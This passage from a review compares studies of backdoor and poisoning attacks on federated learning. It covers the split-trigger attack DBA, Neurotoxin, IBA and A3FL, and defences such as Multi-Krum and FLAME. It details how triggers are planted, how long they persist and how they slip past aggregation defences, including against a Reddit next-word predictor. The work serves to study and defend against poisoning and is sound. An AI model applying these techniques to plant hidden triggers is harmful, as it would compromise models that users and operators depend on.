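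Model replacement was also very effective on text. Dao and colleagues used it against a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts and a tweet sentiment classifier. The attack success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended, although in these tests the malicious clients made up 10% of the population and poisoned all their examples.

Neurotoxin's advantage turned out to depend on whether the malicious clients all train on the same data, a detail that papers rarely discuss. Clients that share data avoid roughly the same parameters. When Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client its own data, the clients avoided different parameters, so together they changed more of the parameters that honest training soon overwrites. An attacker who has taken over real devices could copy one dataset to all of them, but that requires communication between the devices.

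### Errors in code and the cost of attacking

Some published results depended on mistakes in the code. Dao and colleagues found that most implementations add the trigger after preprocessing such as normalisation, whereas a real attacker would have to add it to the original image. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises the trigger pattern during training, allowed pixel values that no real image could have. When Dao and colleagues corrected this, the attack became much weaker, though it still succeeded 96.9% of the time against plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

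Another attack, 3DFed, came with a faulty version of a defence called DeepSight. This version measured distances between groups of clients incorrectly, which made it worse at finding malicious updates. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which can make a backdoor seem to generalise better than it does.

A high attack success rate may not be evidence of a backdoor. IBA, an attack that trains a second network to generate a trigger for each image, reached 100% on CIFAR-10 under almost every defence in BackFed. But its triggers already worked on up to 60% of test images before any malicious client had poisoned the model. They were acting as adversarial examples, so poisoning accounts only for the rest of the success rate.

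IBA also requires malicious clients to keep training until the trigger reaches a set success rate on their own data, so a server that stops waiting after a fixed time might never receive their updates. In FLPoison's timing test, with a small network on MNIST, the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as ordinary training because the attacker has to simulate Krum repeatedly. Attacks that only compute a mean and standard deviation were much faster.

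Defences take time too. In the same test, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the two kinds of median took 15 to 53 times as long as a plain average, DnC took 735 times as long, and DeepSight 1.71 million times. These multiples are so large partly because averaging takes so little time. On FEMNIST, Dao and colleagues measured between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds per round for eight aggregation rules, including the plain average at 0.35.

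The loss of accuracy was a more serious problem. Without any attack, FEMNIST accuracy was 74.8% with a plain average, 73.3% with norm clipping and 54.1% with the median. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, reached only 10.2%.

### Splitting a trigger among clients

In a distributed backdoor, several malicious clients each train on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. The best-known version is DBA, from 2020. Its trigger can be four short bars near the corner of an image. Each of four clients adds one bar to some of its training images and gives them the attacker's label. The DBA paper reported that splitting the trigger was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than having one attacker train on all of it.

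Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, object that the distributed attack differs from the single-attacker one in more than its split trigger. It also has four attackers instead of one, and they send more malicious updates. In a review of 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors, they found none that compared a split trigger with the whole trigger used by the same attackers.

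They then ran that comparison. The server drew ten of 100 clients each round, and the data were non-IID. The malicious clients could be drawn for 200 rounds, after which 100 rounds of honest training followed. These are the average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

| Attackers and trigger | End of the attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
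| Four attackers, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Using four attackers instead of one raised the success rate by about 36 points at both times. Splitting the trigger made almost no difference at first, but the split backdoor then faded faster. Across all the settings tested, extra attackers raised the average success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points. Splitting changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when training could be tuned to the same extent for the split and unsplit versions.

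Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's advantage and found that it came from attacking four times, not from splitting the trigger. They used a version of the original schedule, in which four attackers send boosted updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had sent one update. Four attackers using the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four whole-trigger attackers.

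Dao and colleagues had already found DBA weaker than a fixed pattern when both used the same number of attackers and their whole triggers had the same number of pixels. DBA's success rate was 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for the fixed pattern. They attribute the difference to random client selection, whereas the original tests had all the attackers take part in the same rounds.

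The later experiments suggest another cause, which is that the split trigger was trained too little. On MNIST with a small convolutional network, it trailed the whole trigger by 56.1 points under random selection and still by 53.6 when all four attackers took part in every round. On clothing images, taking part together narrowed the gap from 53.8 points to 20.5. In both cases the gap disappeared when the malicious clients made six passes over their data per round instead of two. Two passes had been chosen because they were enough for the whole trigger, but a piece with a quarter of the pixels apparently needs more.

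A model trained on pieces of the trigger can be fooled by one piece alone. In the main tests, the best single piece typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger. If all four bars fooled the model on 90% of images, one bar alone would fool it on about 77%. For models trained on the whole trigger, the best single piece typically worked 19% as often, which would be about 17% of images in the same example. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that use DBA to test attacks or defences, and none measured whether single pieces worked alone.

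Splitting did help when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10, moving the four bars to the corners of the image raised the split trigger's success rate after 100 honest rounds by 28.5 points and the whole trigger's by 2.3, which put the split trigger 16.6 points ahead. The split trigger also did better with another network, with greyscale images and, by a small margin, with traffic signs.

The corner version was also harder to remove. After repair with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, the split backdoor still worked on 58.4% of images and the whole one on 35.4%, although they had started only 7.1 percentage points apart. Lian and colleagues treat the corner results as exploratory. They designed these tests after seeing the main results, used five runs per setting, and changed both the distance between the bars and their position in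 the image.

### The same defences in three studies

All three studies tested Multi-Krum and FLAME against backdoors on CIFAR-10. The attack success rates below are not strictly comparable, because FLPoison reports averages over several attacks and settings, while the other two report results for one fixed trigger.

| Defence | Zhang and colleagues | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
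| Plain average | 57.9% | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 8.6% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| FLAME | 17.9% | 84.2% | 27.7% |

The results for Multi-Krum agree well, although Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. The results for FLAME conflict. In BackFed, FLAME detected only 11.5% of malicious updates and left the model more exposed than plain averaging did.

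Small choices in the code can produce differences of this size. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which stores running averages of each layer's values alongside the weights. Lian and colleagues at first passed these averages through the defences together with the weights, and all 20 of their FLAME runs on CIFAR-10 broke down within eight rounds. After they kept the averages out of the defence's calculations, FLAME worked. The same correction raised the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted from about 26% to about 60%.

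Another finding common to the studies is that Neurotoxin gave no reliable advantage. Lian and colleagues tested their own adaptation of Neurotoxin with a single attacker, so differences in data between malicious clients could not explain the result. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the adaptation's success rate was 8.3 points below the ordinary attack's when the attack ended and 3.8 points below it after 100 honest rounds. They caution that the original Neurotoxin, with its own tuning, might do better.

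Multi-Krum's good results may not carry over to other data. Dao and colleagues found that it caught 83% of malicious updates that carried a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, but 26% on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting.
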